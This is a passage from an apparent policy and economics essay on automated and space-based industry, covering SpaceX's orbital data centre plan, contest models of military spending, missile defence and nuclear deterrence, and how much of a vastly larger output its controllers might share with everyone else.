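SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of radio frequencies, for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres for AI. The company called this a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in FCC, 2026), meaning one that can use the full power of its star.

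A million satellites would be a very small first step. At 150 kilowatts each, the figure in Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026), they would use 150 gigawatts. That is about 4% of the world's electricity, but it would have to double 51 times to equal the Sun's output.

The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. SpaceX must launch one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). These deadlines stop companies from holding frequencies they don't use, but a company with seven years to launch one satellite is under little pressure at first. Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat opposed the approval (Slashdot, 2026, *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites*). Astronomers objected that the satellites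 would damage their view of the sky, but the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the satellites would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence".

SpaceX plans to launch the first of these satellites in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. The company put about 2,200 tonnes into orbit in 2025. At that rate, launching a million satellites would take about 900 years, even if each weighed only two tonnes. The plan therefore depends on Starship, a much larger reusable rocket that has only just begun to deploy satellites.

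SpaceX has money to spend. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports revenue of $14.6 billion for the quarter and capital spending of $19.6 billion, which the company expected to roughly double in the next quarter. But the AI business behind much of this revenue rents out data centres on Earth. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that orbital data centres and lunar industry might never be commercially viable (AllMind, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*). If they succeed, Elon Musk will have the final say over them, because his shares carry enough votes to choose the whole board.

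Other companies have started smaller. Smith cites a list of nine companies that plan data centres in orbit, five of them American. The Chinese company ADA Space launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites in May 2025, and the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's data-centre chips in November 2025. Google has said it will launch two test satellites by early 2027. The ADA Space and Starcloud launches show that computers can run in orbit, which few engineers doubted, but they don't show that running them there is cheaper than running them on the ground.

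Governments have mostly paid for exploration. NASA's inspector general estimated that the Artemis programme to return astronauts to the Moon would cost $93 billion by 2025. China brought back samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024, aims to land astronauts by 2030, and plans a research station with Russia in the 2030s. These programmes have rockets, budgets and staff, but their plans are for bases rather than self-replicating factories.

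Competition for sites has already begun. In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, told the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon, with a target of 2030. The reactor would produce 100 kilowatts, less than one of SpaceX's proposed satellites would use. Duffy warned that if China and Russia put a reactor there first, they might declare a keep-out zone that hindered American plans.

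### What people on Earth would gain or lose

Controllers who put all their output into expansion would leave nothing for anyone else. If they had no rivals, they could easily share some of it, because sharing would slow them down only a little. Suppose their industry doubles every year when they reinvest everything. Giving the population 1% of output each year would add less than three months to the time needed for 31 doublings, and giving 10% would add about two and a half years.

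In a race for resources in space, a country that gave more to its people could end up claiming much less. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one reinvests everything while the other gives its people 10%. After 31 years the first has nearly five times as much industry and could claim about 83% of the resources. If the second gives only 1%, the first ends up just 17% larger. Even a peaceful race could therefore push governments to keep their people's share very low. An agreement that fixed each country's share of space in advance would remove that pressure, though it would not force any government to give its people more.

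Waste heat also limits how much of the output people could use on Earth. If satellites beamed down 100 times as much energy as people use today, the planet would warm by roughly 1°C, even though that energy would be only one part in 220 billion of the Sun's output. People who stayed on Earth could benefit from a larger share only by owning things in space or by receiving information, such as the results of computing done there.

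Moving industry into space could free land and energy on Earth. SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites would greatly reduce the environmental impact of data centres on the ground, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*. In the early years, the move could easily use more land and energy on Earth, because factories here would have to build the rockets, chips and satellites. It would free them only once industry in space could make its own machines, and only if the controllers didn't keep expanding on Earth as well. By then they would have less reason to take farmland for solar panels, since Earth would be a small part of what they owned.

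People on Earth would also depend on the controllers for daylight, because a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would lie between Earth and the Sun. The controllers could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of their energy, but nobody on Earth could force them to do it.

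## Weapons and fortification

Anyone who claims territory or energy, on Earth or in space, also has to defend it. Two groups that control automated industries of similar size could each use their factories to make weapons and seize what the other owns. Both would be better off if neither did, but no court or police force could enforce an agreement between them, so neither can safely rely on the other's promise.

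### Why rivals arm

Economists analyse such rivalries with contest models. In the simplest one, each rival's chance of winning a prize equals its share of all the money spent on arms:

expected gain = (own arms ÷ total arms) × prize − own arms

Suppose two equal rivals want a prize worth $100 billion. If neither armed, they could split it and get $50 billion each. But if one stayed unarmed, the other could take everything with a few rifles. If one spent $10 billion, the other would do best to spend about $22 billion, and the first would then want to spend more. They stop at $25 billion each, where neither would gain by changing its spending. Each still has an even chance of winning, but after paying for its arms it can expect only $25 billion.

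Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the general result for *n* equal rivals:

total spending = prize × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

| Equal rivals | Spent by each | Spent in total | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

In these examples the prize exists before anyone arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, also study rivals who must split their resources between making weapons and making goods, when the winner takes all the goods. Two equal rivals again put half their resources into weapons. They may agree to divide the goods without fighting, but both still arm because the better-armed side can demand more.

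### What a dominant power would spend

Unequal rivals spend less. If one side can make weapons *k* times as cheaply as the other, Corchón's results imply that

total spending = prize × 2*k* ÷ (1 + *k*)²

Spending falls from 50% of the prize when the two sides are equal to 17% when *k* is 10 and 2% when *k* is 100. When *k* is 100, the leader has a 99% chance of winning, so the weaker side barely competes.

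A leader has to spend more on weapons against a rival with nothing to lose. In the model of weapons and goods, a rival with a tenth of the leader's resources puts everything into weapons, and the leader responds by spending 23% of its own resources on them. Against a rival with a hundredth of its resources, the leader spends 9%.

Heavy arming is therefore more plausible in a world with several controllers than in a world with one. The opening scenario gives fleets of drones and missile defences to a council that no rival can catch up with. In the model, such a council would do most of its arming while rivals were still close behind, and could later use the factories for something else.

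The end of the Cold War partly supports this. A chart in Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, shows world military spending falling after the Soviet Union collapsed. American military spending fell from about 6% of GDP in the mid-1980s to about 3% in 2000. But the United States still spent far more than any other country, partly because it had promised to defend its allies.

### Where the model fails

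The world spent $2.9 trillion, or 2.5% of its output, on its armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). That is far below the 50% or more that the model predicts when rivals compete for everything. In the model, two equal rivals would spend 2.5% of output if only 5% of it were contested. Most property is not contested, because conquering a modern economy usually costs more than it brings in. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) attributes much of the security of property within countries to law, capable government and social norms, although people still spend heavily on lawsuits and lobbying.

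The simple model also describes a single contest. Governments deal with one another for decades, so each can hold back as long as the other does and rearm if it cheats. They can form alliances too, which in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's analysis reduce total spending.

The model fits nuclear weapons badly because it assumes that more arms always improve the odds and that the winner collects an undamaged prize. A country that can certainly destroy its attacker's cities gains little from another thousand warheads, and a nuclear war would ruin much of what the two sides were fighting over.

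How strongly arms spending affects the odds of winning is also unknown. If a side's odds rose with the square root of its spending rather than in direct proportion to it, two equal rivals would together spend 25% of the prize instead of 50%. In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of this relationship. The model is therefore a better guide to what makes spending rise or fall than to how much rivals would spend.

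Automation could still push spending up by giving rivals more to fight over. No country owns the resources of space, so rivals could compete for them without first conquering anyone. Factories that ran themselves would also be more useful to a conqueror than factories whose workers might strike or flee.

### What countries have spent

Economic historians' estimates for the Second World War are shares of national income, which is a little smaller than GDP, so they are only roughly comparable with the later figures in this table.

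| Country and date | Military share of output |
|---|---|
| Germany, 1943 | about 70% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | about 60% |
| Britain, 1943 | about 55% |
| United States, 1944 | about 40% |
| United States, 1953 | about 14% |
| Soviet Union, 1980s | perhaps 15%, though estimates vary widely |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 40% |
| Russia, 2025 | 7.5% |
| United States, 2025 | 3.1% |
| China, 2025 | 1.7% |

Civilians fared very differently in countries with similarly large war efforts. By official measures, American consumption rose slightly during the Second World War because the country began with idle factories and unemployed workers, although civilians could not buy new cars. British consumption per person fell by around 15%. In the Soviet Union it fell by a third or more, and many people starved. American consumption per person more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, despite the Cold War arms race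 throughout that period.

Russia's present war effort is smaller but still takes money from civilian programmes. SIPRI reports that the military took 20% of Russian government spending in 2025, the highest share it has recorded for the country, and that the published budget for civilian social policy has shrunk steadily since 2022. Ukraine can spend 40% of its output on defence partly because foreign aid pays for much of its civilian government.

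Russia and Ukraine also illustrate what economists call the paradox of power, the tendency of the poorer side in a conflict to devote a larger share of its resources to fighting. SIPRI's figures imply that Russia's economy is about 12 times the size of Ukraine's, but its military budget is only a little over twice as large.

Countries have put half their output into weapons only in wars for survival. Even two hostile superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons spent a much smaller share. But wartime governments also had to feed the people who made the weapons and fought with them, which limited military spending. Full automation would remove that limit. Whether rulers then spent more would depend on how much they feared one another and on whether citizens could still vote them out.

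### What automated factories would change

An automated arms industry would never run short of workers, so its size would depend on machines, materials and energy. If its output doubled every year, each year's production would exceed that of all earlier years combined. A country with a large fleet of ships and aircraft could then have fewer weapons than others had built in the previous two years.

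Building weapons would also slow industrial growth. Suppose factories produce half their own value each year, and two countries start out equal. One reinvests all its output, while the other spends a fifth on weapons and reinvests the rest. After ten years, the first has twice as much industry as the second. If it then switched all its factories to weapons, it could match the second country's entire arsenal in about three months.

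A ruler who expected a long peace would do best to arm late, but would be open to attack until then. Rivals could not judge the danger by counting weapons, because a factory that made tractors might switch to drones within months. Fear of a sudden switch could lead both sides to arm earlier than either wanted.

Controllers could protect the factories themselves by burying or scattering them. Burying industry is expensive today. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that a very large project could cost several hundred billion dollars. An underground data centre would also be hard to cool, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Robots would make digging cheaper, but a buried factory would still need power and a way to get rid of its heat.

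Scattering factories makes it harder to destroy them all at once, although some plants, such as those that make advanced chips, are hard to divide. An industry that survived an attack with a tenth of its machines and doubled every year would return to its original size in a little over three years. But an undamaged rival that started at the same size and grew at the same rate would by then be ten times as large, so a successful first attack could still decide the outcome.

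### Attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of stopping the attack. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add it to the contest model with a number, *φ*, between 0 and 1. If *D* is the defender's spending and *A* is the attacker's,

defender's chance of winning = *φD* ÷ [*φD* + (1 − *φ*)*A*]

The defender's advantage is measured by *φ*, and neither side has an advantage when it is 0.5. When *φ* is 0.9, a defender with a ninth of the attacker's arms has an even chance of winning. A strong advantage also reduces spending on arms, because extra arms do less to change the result. By Corchón's formulas, two sides that value the prize equally would spend a total of 18% of its value on arms when *φ* is 0.9, compared with 50% when it is 0.5.

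Cheap defence would make it easier for anyone to keep what they already held. A small country could protect its land and factories without matching a great power's budget. But a country that had taken most of the good sites in space could also keep them against everyone who objected later, and a ruler with loyal machines could hold out against a whole population. The division of property when defence became cheap might then last a very long time.

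The balance could also differ by weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biological weapons, because a pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure. They see a similar advantage in cyberattacks on power and water systems, whose operators may take years to fix known flaws. An industry run entirely by software might therefore be safe from bombs but still lose control of its factories to hackers. But AI could also help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers used them, especially in new systems that they could update quickly.

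### The price of a missile shield

Stopping nuclear missiles now costs far more than launching them. President Trump has proposed a missile shield for the United States called Golden Dome, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system of the kind he ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of the money would pay for interceptors in orbit, meant to hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites. The number is so high because satellites keep moving, and only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment.

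*Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (Washington Technology, 2026) puts the cost of this layer at about $730 billion, or $73 billion for each missile it could engage. If a missile costs the attacker $200 million, the defender pays 365 times as much. Some physicists are more pessimistic. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society report estimating that 1,600 or more interceptors would be needed for each modern solid-fuel missile.

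Mass production could make a space-based shield against intercontinental missiles affordable. Russia and China may have about 750 of these missiles between them. At $73 billion per missile engaged, a shield that could engage them all would cost about $55 trillion, half of the world's annual output. If automated factories cut the price 100-fold, the shield would cost $550 billion, less than the American military spends in a year.

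But if the attacker's missiles also became 100 times cheaper, the defender would still pay 365 times as much to stop each missile as the attacker paid to build it. If both countries spent the same share of output, the defender would need an economy 365 times as large as its rival's, which would take between eight and nine more doublings. A country could get that far ahead only with a long lead or very fast growth. Better interceptors could lower the ratio, while decoys and weapons that fly low or come from submarines would raise it.

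Ground-based defences cost less, and without the space interceptors the CBO's system would cost $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). With or without them, the system would defend against small attacks. A full-scale attack by an equal or nearly equal power could overwhelm even the complete system, the CBO warns in a passage quoted by DefenseScoop (2026). Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a similarly limited purpose. A decapitation attack targets a country's leaders, so part of the shield's purpose would be to keep them alive and able to give orders.

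Congress had approved roughly $24 billion by May 2026, well below these estimates. The programme's director expected to need $185 billion over ten years, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026). He told legislators that he would not put the space interceptors into production unless they were affordable. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports his warning that the effort would probably end without more money.

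In November, Senate appropriators proposed a large cut to the $17 billion that Trump had requested for the Golden Dome missile shield (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The Republican-led committee objected to the programme's reliance on a special budget procedure, which it thought threatened the shield's success, rather than to missile defence itself. The proposal shows that a legislature can still hold back a weapons programme the president wants, though a ruler who owned the factories might not need the legislature's funding.

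### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to be able to strike back. Even an imperfect shield can weaken that expectation. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and its rival's shield has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the country launches all of them, the shield has only a 5% chance of stopping every one. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 270 on the ground, its shield has a 74% chance of stopping the remaining 30.

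The shield is therefore most useful to a country that strikes first. Knowing this, its rival may build more missiles or keep its forces ready to launch at short notice. If the rival had 3,000 warheads, a first strike that again destroyed 90% of them would leave 300, and the chance of stopping them all would fall back to 5%. Cheap defence could lead countries to build many more missiles as well as many more interceptors.

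The most dangerous time may come before the shield is finished. A country that expects to lose its ability to retaliate in two years has a reason to attack now. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, although the stakes looked enormous at the time.

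Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports the CBO's point that a shield could also encourage rivals to launch large attacks, because a large attack might get through where a small one would not.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to stop one another from gaining this kind of dominance through AI, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one government came close to building AI that could overpower everyone else, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Each government would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences under that treaty so that each stayed vulnerable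 to the other. The United States withdrew in 2002.

Critics object that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody can easily tell when a rival's AI project has become too dangerous, so governments might attack too early or too late. Sabotage may only delay a project, and the threat of it would encourage governments to hide their work. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could also start a war, which the threat of attack is meant to prevent.

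Some of these objections apply less to self-replicating industry. Mines, smelters and power stations are much easier to see from a satellite than a change in a computer program. But there would be far more of them, most would have civilian uses, and one surviving complex could rebuild the rest. Rivals would have the best chance of stopping the expansion in its first years, while the network was small and still bought parts from abroad. But in those years they would also find it hardest to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary industrial boom.

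A country with an advantage might still not dare to use it. In the example, the country that struck first would have a 26% chance of losing at least one city, and it could not have tested its shield against a real attack. Its rival might also have hidden submarines or other ways to retaliate. Controllers who already expected to outgrow everyone else would have particularly good reason to wait.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

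Armies are already buying cheap weapons in large numbers. According to SIPRI, Russia has moved towards high volumes of cheaper systems, especially drones, which have partly made up for its losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. Ukraine made around two million drones in 2024. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, about 1.4% of US military spending. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims to buy several hundred thousand small attack drones for about $1 billion, or a few thousand dollars each. People still build most of these weapons and choose most of their targets, so the programmes show demand for mass-produced arms rather than an automated arms industry.

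The United States and China have begun to discuss limits on military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account did call for keeping AI "always under human control".

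A rule requiring human approval for strikes could prevent some accidents, but it would not limit the number of weapons. Its effect on the concentration of power would depend on how many people it required. If a person had to approve every strike, an army of a million drones would need thousands of operators, any of whom could refuse an unlawful order. But a ruler could comply alone if the rule let one person approve a whole campaign.

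### Private shelters

Some wealthy people have begun to fortify their homes. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has built a compound in Hawaii with an underground shelter, at a reported cost of about $270 million, including the land. Others have bought flats in converted missile silos or remote land in New Zealand.

These sums are tiny compared with state military spending. One market estimate put American sales of bomb and fallout shelters at $137 million in 2023. The world's armed forces spend that much in about 25 minutes, and the American military spends the reported cost of Zuckerberg's compound in two and a half hours. Companies and households spend far more on guards than on shelters, but most of those guards protect shops, offices and warehouses from ordinary crime.

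A private shelter might help its owner survive a riot or a few weeks of fallout, but it offers little protection against a government that wants to get in. It also depends on the people who guard and repair it. The writer Douglas Rushkoff has described a meeting where a group of very rich men asked him how they could keep control of their guards after a collapse, when money might be worthless. Obedient robots would solve that problem, but an owner holding off an army would also need factories to replace the robots and a power supply to run them.

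## What a small share of a very large output would be worth

If output grew large enough, controllers could spend 99% of it on rockets, missiles and shelters and still leave a fortune for everyone else. A group's share (the fraction of output it receives) could therefore be tiny while its level (the absolute amount it receives) was high.

### The arithmetic

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, or roughly $12,500 for each of 8 billion people. Ten doublings would make output 1,024 times as large, or about $12.8 million per person. The table shows what each person would receive if the population divided its share equally.

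| Population's share | After 5 doublings | After 7 doublings | After 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40,000 | $160,000 | $1,280,000 |
| 1% | $4,000 | $16,000 | $128,000 |
| 0.1% | $400 | $1,600 | $12,800 |
| 0.01% | $40 | $160 | $1,280 |

After output had doubled ten times, people would be worse off than today's average only if their share fell below about 0.1%. The council in the opening scenario gives the population 1 or 2%, which would be $128,000 to $256,000 per person. Even 0.7%, the smallest share that would prevent a revolt if 99 revolts in 100 failed, would be about $90,000 per person.

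These sums depend on growth continuing. If it stopped after five doublings, output would be 32 times today's level, but a 1% share would be worth only a third of today's average. After ten doublings, energy use would equal about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a large part of the growth would have to happen in space or come from using energy more efficiently.

### What the sum leaves out

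The population might not divide its share equally. If the controllers gave the whole 1% to the roughly 340 million people in the United States, each American would receive about $3 million and the other 7.7 billion people would get nothing.

People also start from very different incomes. American output is about $90,000 per person, so an equal share of 0.1% of the future output would leave most Americans much poorer. But someone who now lives on $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year, would be slightly better off even with an equal share of 0.01%, if prices stayed the same.

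The early years could be the worst. If the population's share of output fell to 1% before growth began, each person would have $125 a year. With output doubling every year, incomes would take between six and seven years to return to $12,500, and most people could not survive that long without savings or help. Wages would probably fall more gradually, but people would keep their present income only if their share halved no faster than output doubled.

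Prices matter too, because a thousandfold rise in output would not mean a thousand times as much of everything. Robots could make cars and medicines very cheap, but they could not make more land in central London. Someone with an income of $128,000 might therefore be able to buy many machines but very little land there.

### What giving costs in a race

Anything that controllers give away is output they cannot use to build more machines. Suppose their industry doubles every year when they reinvest everything, and new machines start work at once. Then

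final stock ÷ stock without giving = 2^(−share given × number of doublings)

| Share of output given for ten years | Loss of final stock | Extra time to reach the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 4 days |
| 1% | 7% | 5 weeks |
| 5% | 29% | 6 months |
| 10% | 50% | 13 months |

(If owners reinvested only once a year, as in the earlier example of a race in space, giving 1% would cost 5% of the final stock and giving 10% would cost 40%.)

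A controller whose rivals are six months behind could give away 1% of output and stay ahead, but would lose the lead by giving away 10%. Three years into the race, when people would need the money most, 1% would come to only $1,000 per person.

Controllers would also have a strong reason to delay giving. If industry doubles every year, a dollar given away at the start costs them $1,024 of industry ten years later, while a dollar given away after nine years costs them $2. Even someone who sincerely wanted to help could decide every year that it was better to keep building and give later.

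This reason would disappear after the race, once industry was using all the space and energy available to it, because giving away a dollar would then cost only that dollar and not the growth it could have funded. A controller with no rivals could also be generous earlier. But controllers might not agree that the race was over, especially if they still feared an attack or wanted to reach other stars first.

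Competition could also drive out those who give, as in the race for space, though giving away 1% would be a far smaller disadvantage than giving away 10%. Trammell and Patel predict that the biggest savers will end up with nearly everything, assuming the rich do not become more philanthropic than they have ever been.

### Is mild goodwill enough?

The optimistic argument is that the people in control would not need to be very generous, because once output was vast, they could make everyone rich for less than they now spend on things they barely notice. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would be enough, and that private charity could also fund this. If a small group kept control, he would expect it to redistribute something while holding on to its power. He also stresses that any payment to people with no leverage is charity, whether it comes from a government or a private donor.

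Foreign aid is a good test of how much countries give to people who cannot vote in them. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their national income. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the United Nations target of 0.7%. Rich democracies spend about 30 times as large a share of output on pensions for their own citizens.

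By the arithmetic above, even 0.26% would be enough, since after ten doublings it would come to about $33,000 for everyone on Earth. But not all aid goes to poor people abroad. Donors spent $23 billion of the total on refugees in their own countries, and some aid serves the donors' own security. Including money from EU institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Direct aid from donor governments to the least developed countries was only about 0.035% of the donors' income. That share would be worth about $4,500 per person after ten doublings, well below today's average.

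Very rich people give a larger fraction of their income, though a small fraction of their wealth. *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning* (Randall, 2026) reports that Americans with at least $30 million gave about $107 billion in 2025, 43% of all giving by people that rich worldwide. That implies a worldwide total of about $250 billion, or about 0.4% of the group's $63.8 trillion in wealth (Altrata, *World Ultra Wealth Report 2026*, 2026). If their wealth earned 6% a year, they gave between 6 and 7% of their income. The 43% may be unreliable, because Randall also gives it as the growth in American giving since 2022, which was actually about 26%. But Americans are about 37% of this group, and using that share instead would not change the result much.

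If 6% of output were given to everybody, each person would become a millionaire several times over within a few years. But today's donors choose their own causes, and education is the most popular. Many also give to foundations that they or their families control. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) found that American foundations with more than $1 billion paid out a median of 5.1% of their assets in 2024, just above the legal minimum of 5%. This suggests that the amount depends more on the law than on generosity. The report comes from an institute that campaigns against concentrated wealth, but the payout figure is hard to explain any other way. Foundations' investments have earned 7.2% a year over the past five years, so a foundation that pays out 5% keeps growing. If returns were 100% a year, foundations would be far more tempted to delay giving.

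Collins and colleagues estimate that tax breaks also cover up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives to charity. Controllers who paid no tax would not have this incentive.

Promises to give are a less reliable guide than actual gifts. Since 2010, 256 individuals, couples and families have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Fortune (2025) reports that only nine have done so. Most of the others are still alive and can still keep the pledge, so the record of signers who have died is more informative. A second Fortune article (2025) reports that of 22 American signers who had died, eight had met the pledge before death.

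Some leaders of AI companies have made larger promises. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions*, published by Transformer, valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, the pledges would be worth about $150 billion if the founders' stakes have not shrunk. That is nearly as much as a year of the world's official aid. Founders could give away the money and still keep control by holding shares with extra votes.

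Elon Musk is harder to predict. In July 2026 an economist challenged him to donate his whole fortune by 2036, and Fortune quotes him as replying that he would do "something along these lines". A month earlier, according to another Fortune report, he had said that the giving of MacKenzie Scott, one of America's largest donors, sadly made the world worse. A controller might care deeply about humanity and still believe that a city on Mars would do more good than a monthly payment.

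Generosity also varies greatly from person to person. Lake (2026) reports in *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts* that Scott gave $7 billion in 2025, more than a third of the total from America's largest gifts. With few controllers, what the population received would therefore depend heavily on who they were. If each had a one-in-three chance of being generous, the population would have a two-in-three chance of getting nothing from a single controller. With ten who decided independently, the chance that none was generous would be under 2%, and a single generous one with a tenth of world output could provide everyone with $12,800 by giving away 1% of that share.

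Present giving therefore supports the optimists' view of how much would be given. If controllers gave at today's rates, and gave to everyone, most people would be better off after ten doublings. But present giving provides much less reason to expect that the money would reach everyone, or arrive before people needed it.

### Land, energy and food

Machines could compete with people for the things people need to live. A farmer who can earn more by leasing a field to a solar company will stop growing wheat there, unless the price of wheat rises enough to match.

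A hectare produces about 3.5 tonnes of wheat a year, and a person living on bread alone would need about 270 kilograms. If a solar farm would pay $10,000 a year to rent the hectare, wheat would have to sell for nearly $2,900 a tonne more than it does now to match that rent, and a year's supply for one person would cost about $830. Someone with an income of $12,800 could easily afford that, but someone with $1,280 would have to spend two-thirds of their income on it. If the rent rose to $100,000, a year's supply would cost $7,800.

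For anything in fixed supply, the population's share of world income matters more than the amount it receives. If everyone spent the same fraction of their income on land, a population with 1% of world income would end up with about 1% of the land. That is 186 square metres each, less than a tenth of the cropland that now feeds one person.

People have starved during a boom before. In Bengal in 1943, wartime spending raised incomes in Calcutta and helped push up the price of rice, while the wages of rural labourers lagged far behind. Between two and three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the food supply was only slightly smaller than usual. His critics think the shortage was worse, but few doubt that the labourers starved because they could not pay the new prices.

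People need very little land and energy compared with what a self-replicating industry would use. Ten times the energy people use today would be only 0.1% of the sunlight reaching Earth. Robots could grow food in stacked greenhouses or make it from chemicals, using much less land. People who already owned land would gain from higher rents, and industry might move into space before it filled the Earth. But none of this would help a tenant whose landlord wanted to build a chip plant on the site next year. Reserving a set amount of land and energy for people would protect them better than giving them a fixed sum of money, which would buy less as prices rose.

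### Relative standing

People also compare themselves with others. Someone with $128,000 a year might feel poor beside a neighbour with $10 million, and both might resent a person who owned a planet. Patel thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone had plenty.

Mowshowitz disagrees, saying he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He also cites a recent review in *Nature* that found economic inequality is not in itself associated with poor well-being or mental health. The review is useful evidence about today's societies, but none has a gap nearly as large as the scenario's.

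People mostly compare themselves with neighbours, colleagues and relatives, so an equal payment might even reduce envy in daily life. It would not help people get things that only a few can have, such as a house on a particular beach, because the controllers could outbid everyone else for all of them. But most people live without a beach house now, and this loss would be small compared with the benefit of a cure for cancer.

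### Gifts that stop

Income that depends on someone else's goodwill can end when that person has a change of mood or priorities, or is replaced. Official aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall. The OECD expects a further decline of 5.8% in 2026.

Controllers could still stop a payment that cost them almost nothing. The American government cut aid even though doing so saved little more than a tenth of 1% of national income. Private donors change their minds too. In June 2026 Warren Buffett, one of the Giving Pledge's founders, broke from what he had called a lifetime pledge to the Gates Foundation.

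Buffett's giving also shows why some controllers might be generous. He once said that he had "never given up a meal, a movie, a vacation trip" to give. *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire* (Fowler 2026) reports that Buffett died in December and that more than $150 billion is going to four foundations run by his children, who have until the end of 2034 to give it out. Fowler thinks this shows how little the very rich give up by being generous, and the optimistic argument depends on that point. But the people who might benefit have no claim on the money until the family decides who gets it.

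Even a 2% chance each year that the payments would stop for good would add up to a 64% chance over 50 years. Even if the payments never stopped, controllers could use them to control people by threatening to cut off anyone who criticised them. Making the income a legal right would help only if somebody could enforce that right against the controllers.

### Rich without a vote

A large income would not give people a say in how their society is run. A person with $128,000 a year could buy a better home but could not stop the controllers from starting a war, watching everyone or putting a swarm of solar collectors between Earth and the Sun. 80,000 Hours points out that very fast progress could weaken democracy even where elections continued. If output doubled every year, the economy would grow 16-fold in the four years between elections, and voters would be judging decisions about conditions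 that no longer existed.

One reply is that most people have little political power now, and many might gladly take the money. They would still lose the ability to strike or withhold their cooperation, and the hope of a better government later. People in democracies would lose more.

Qatar is a hard case for both sides. Its citizens are a small minority of its roughly three million residents. They pay no income tax, and the state provides health care, education and well-paid jobs. Gas supplies most of the money and migrants do most of the work, so the citizens live somewhat like a population supported by machines. Political parties are illegal, and the emir chooses the government. In 2021 citizens elected 30 of the 45 members of the legislative council. In a 2024 referendum, about 90% of voters, by the official count, agreed to let the emir appoint all 45 again.

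A referendum in a country without a free press is weak evidence of what people want, but few Qataris seem eager to exchange their system for a poorer democracy. Qatar's rulers have reasons to keep them content, because the rulers need loyal soldiers and officials and have powerful neighbours who might support a rival. Controllers with robot armies and no rivals would not have those reasons.

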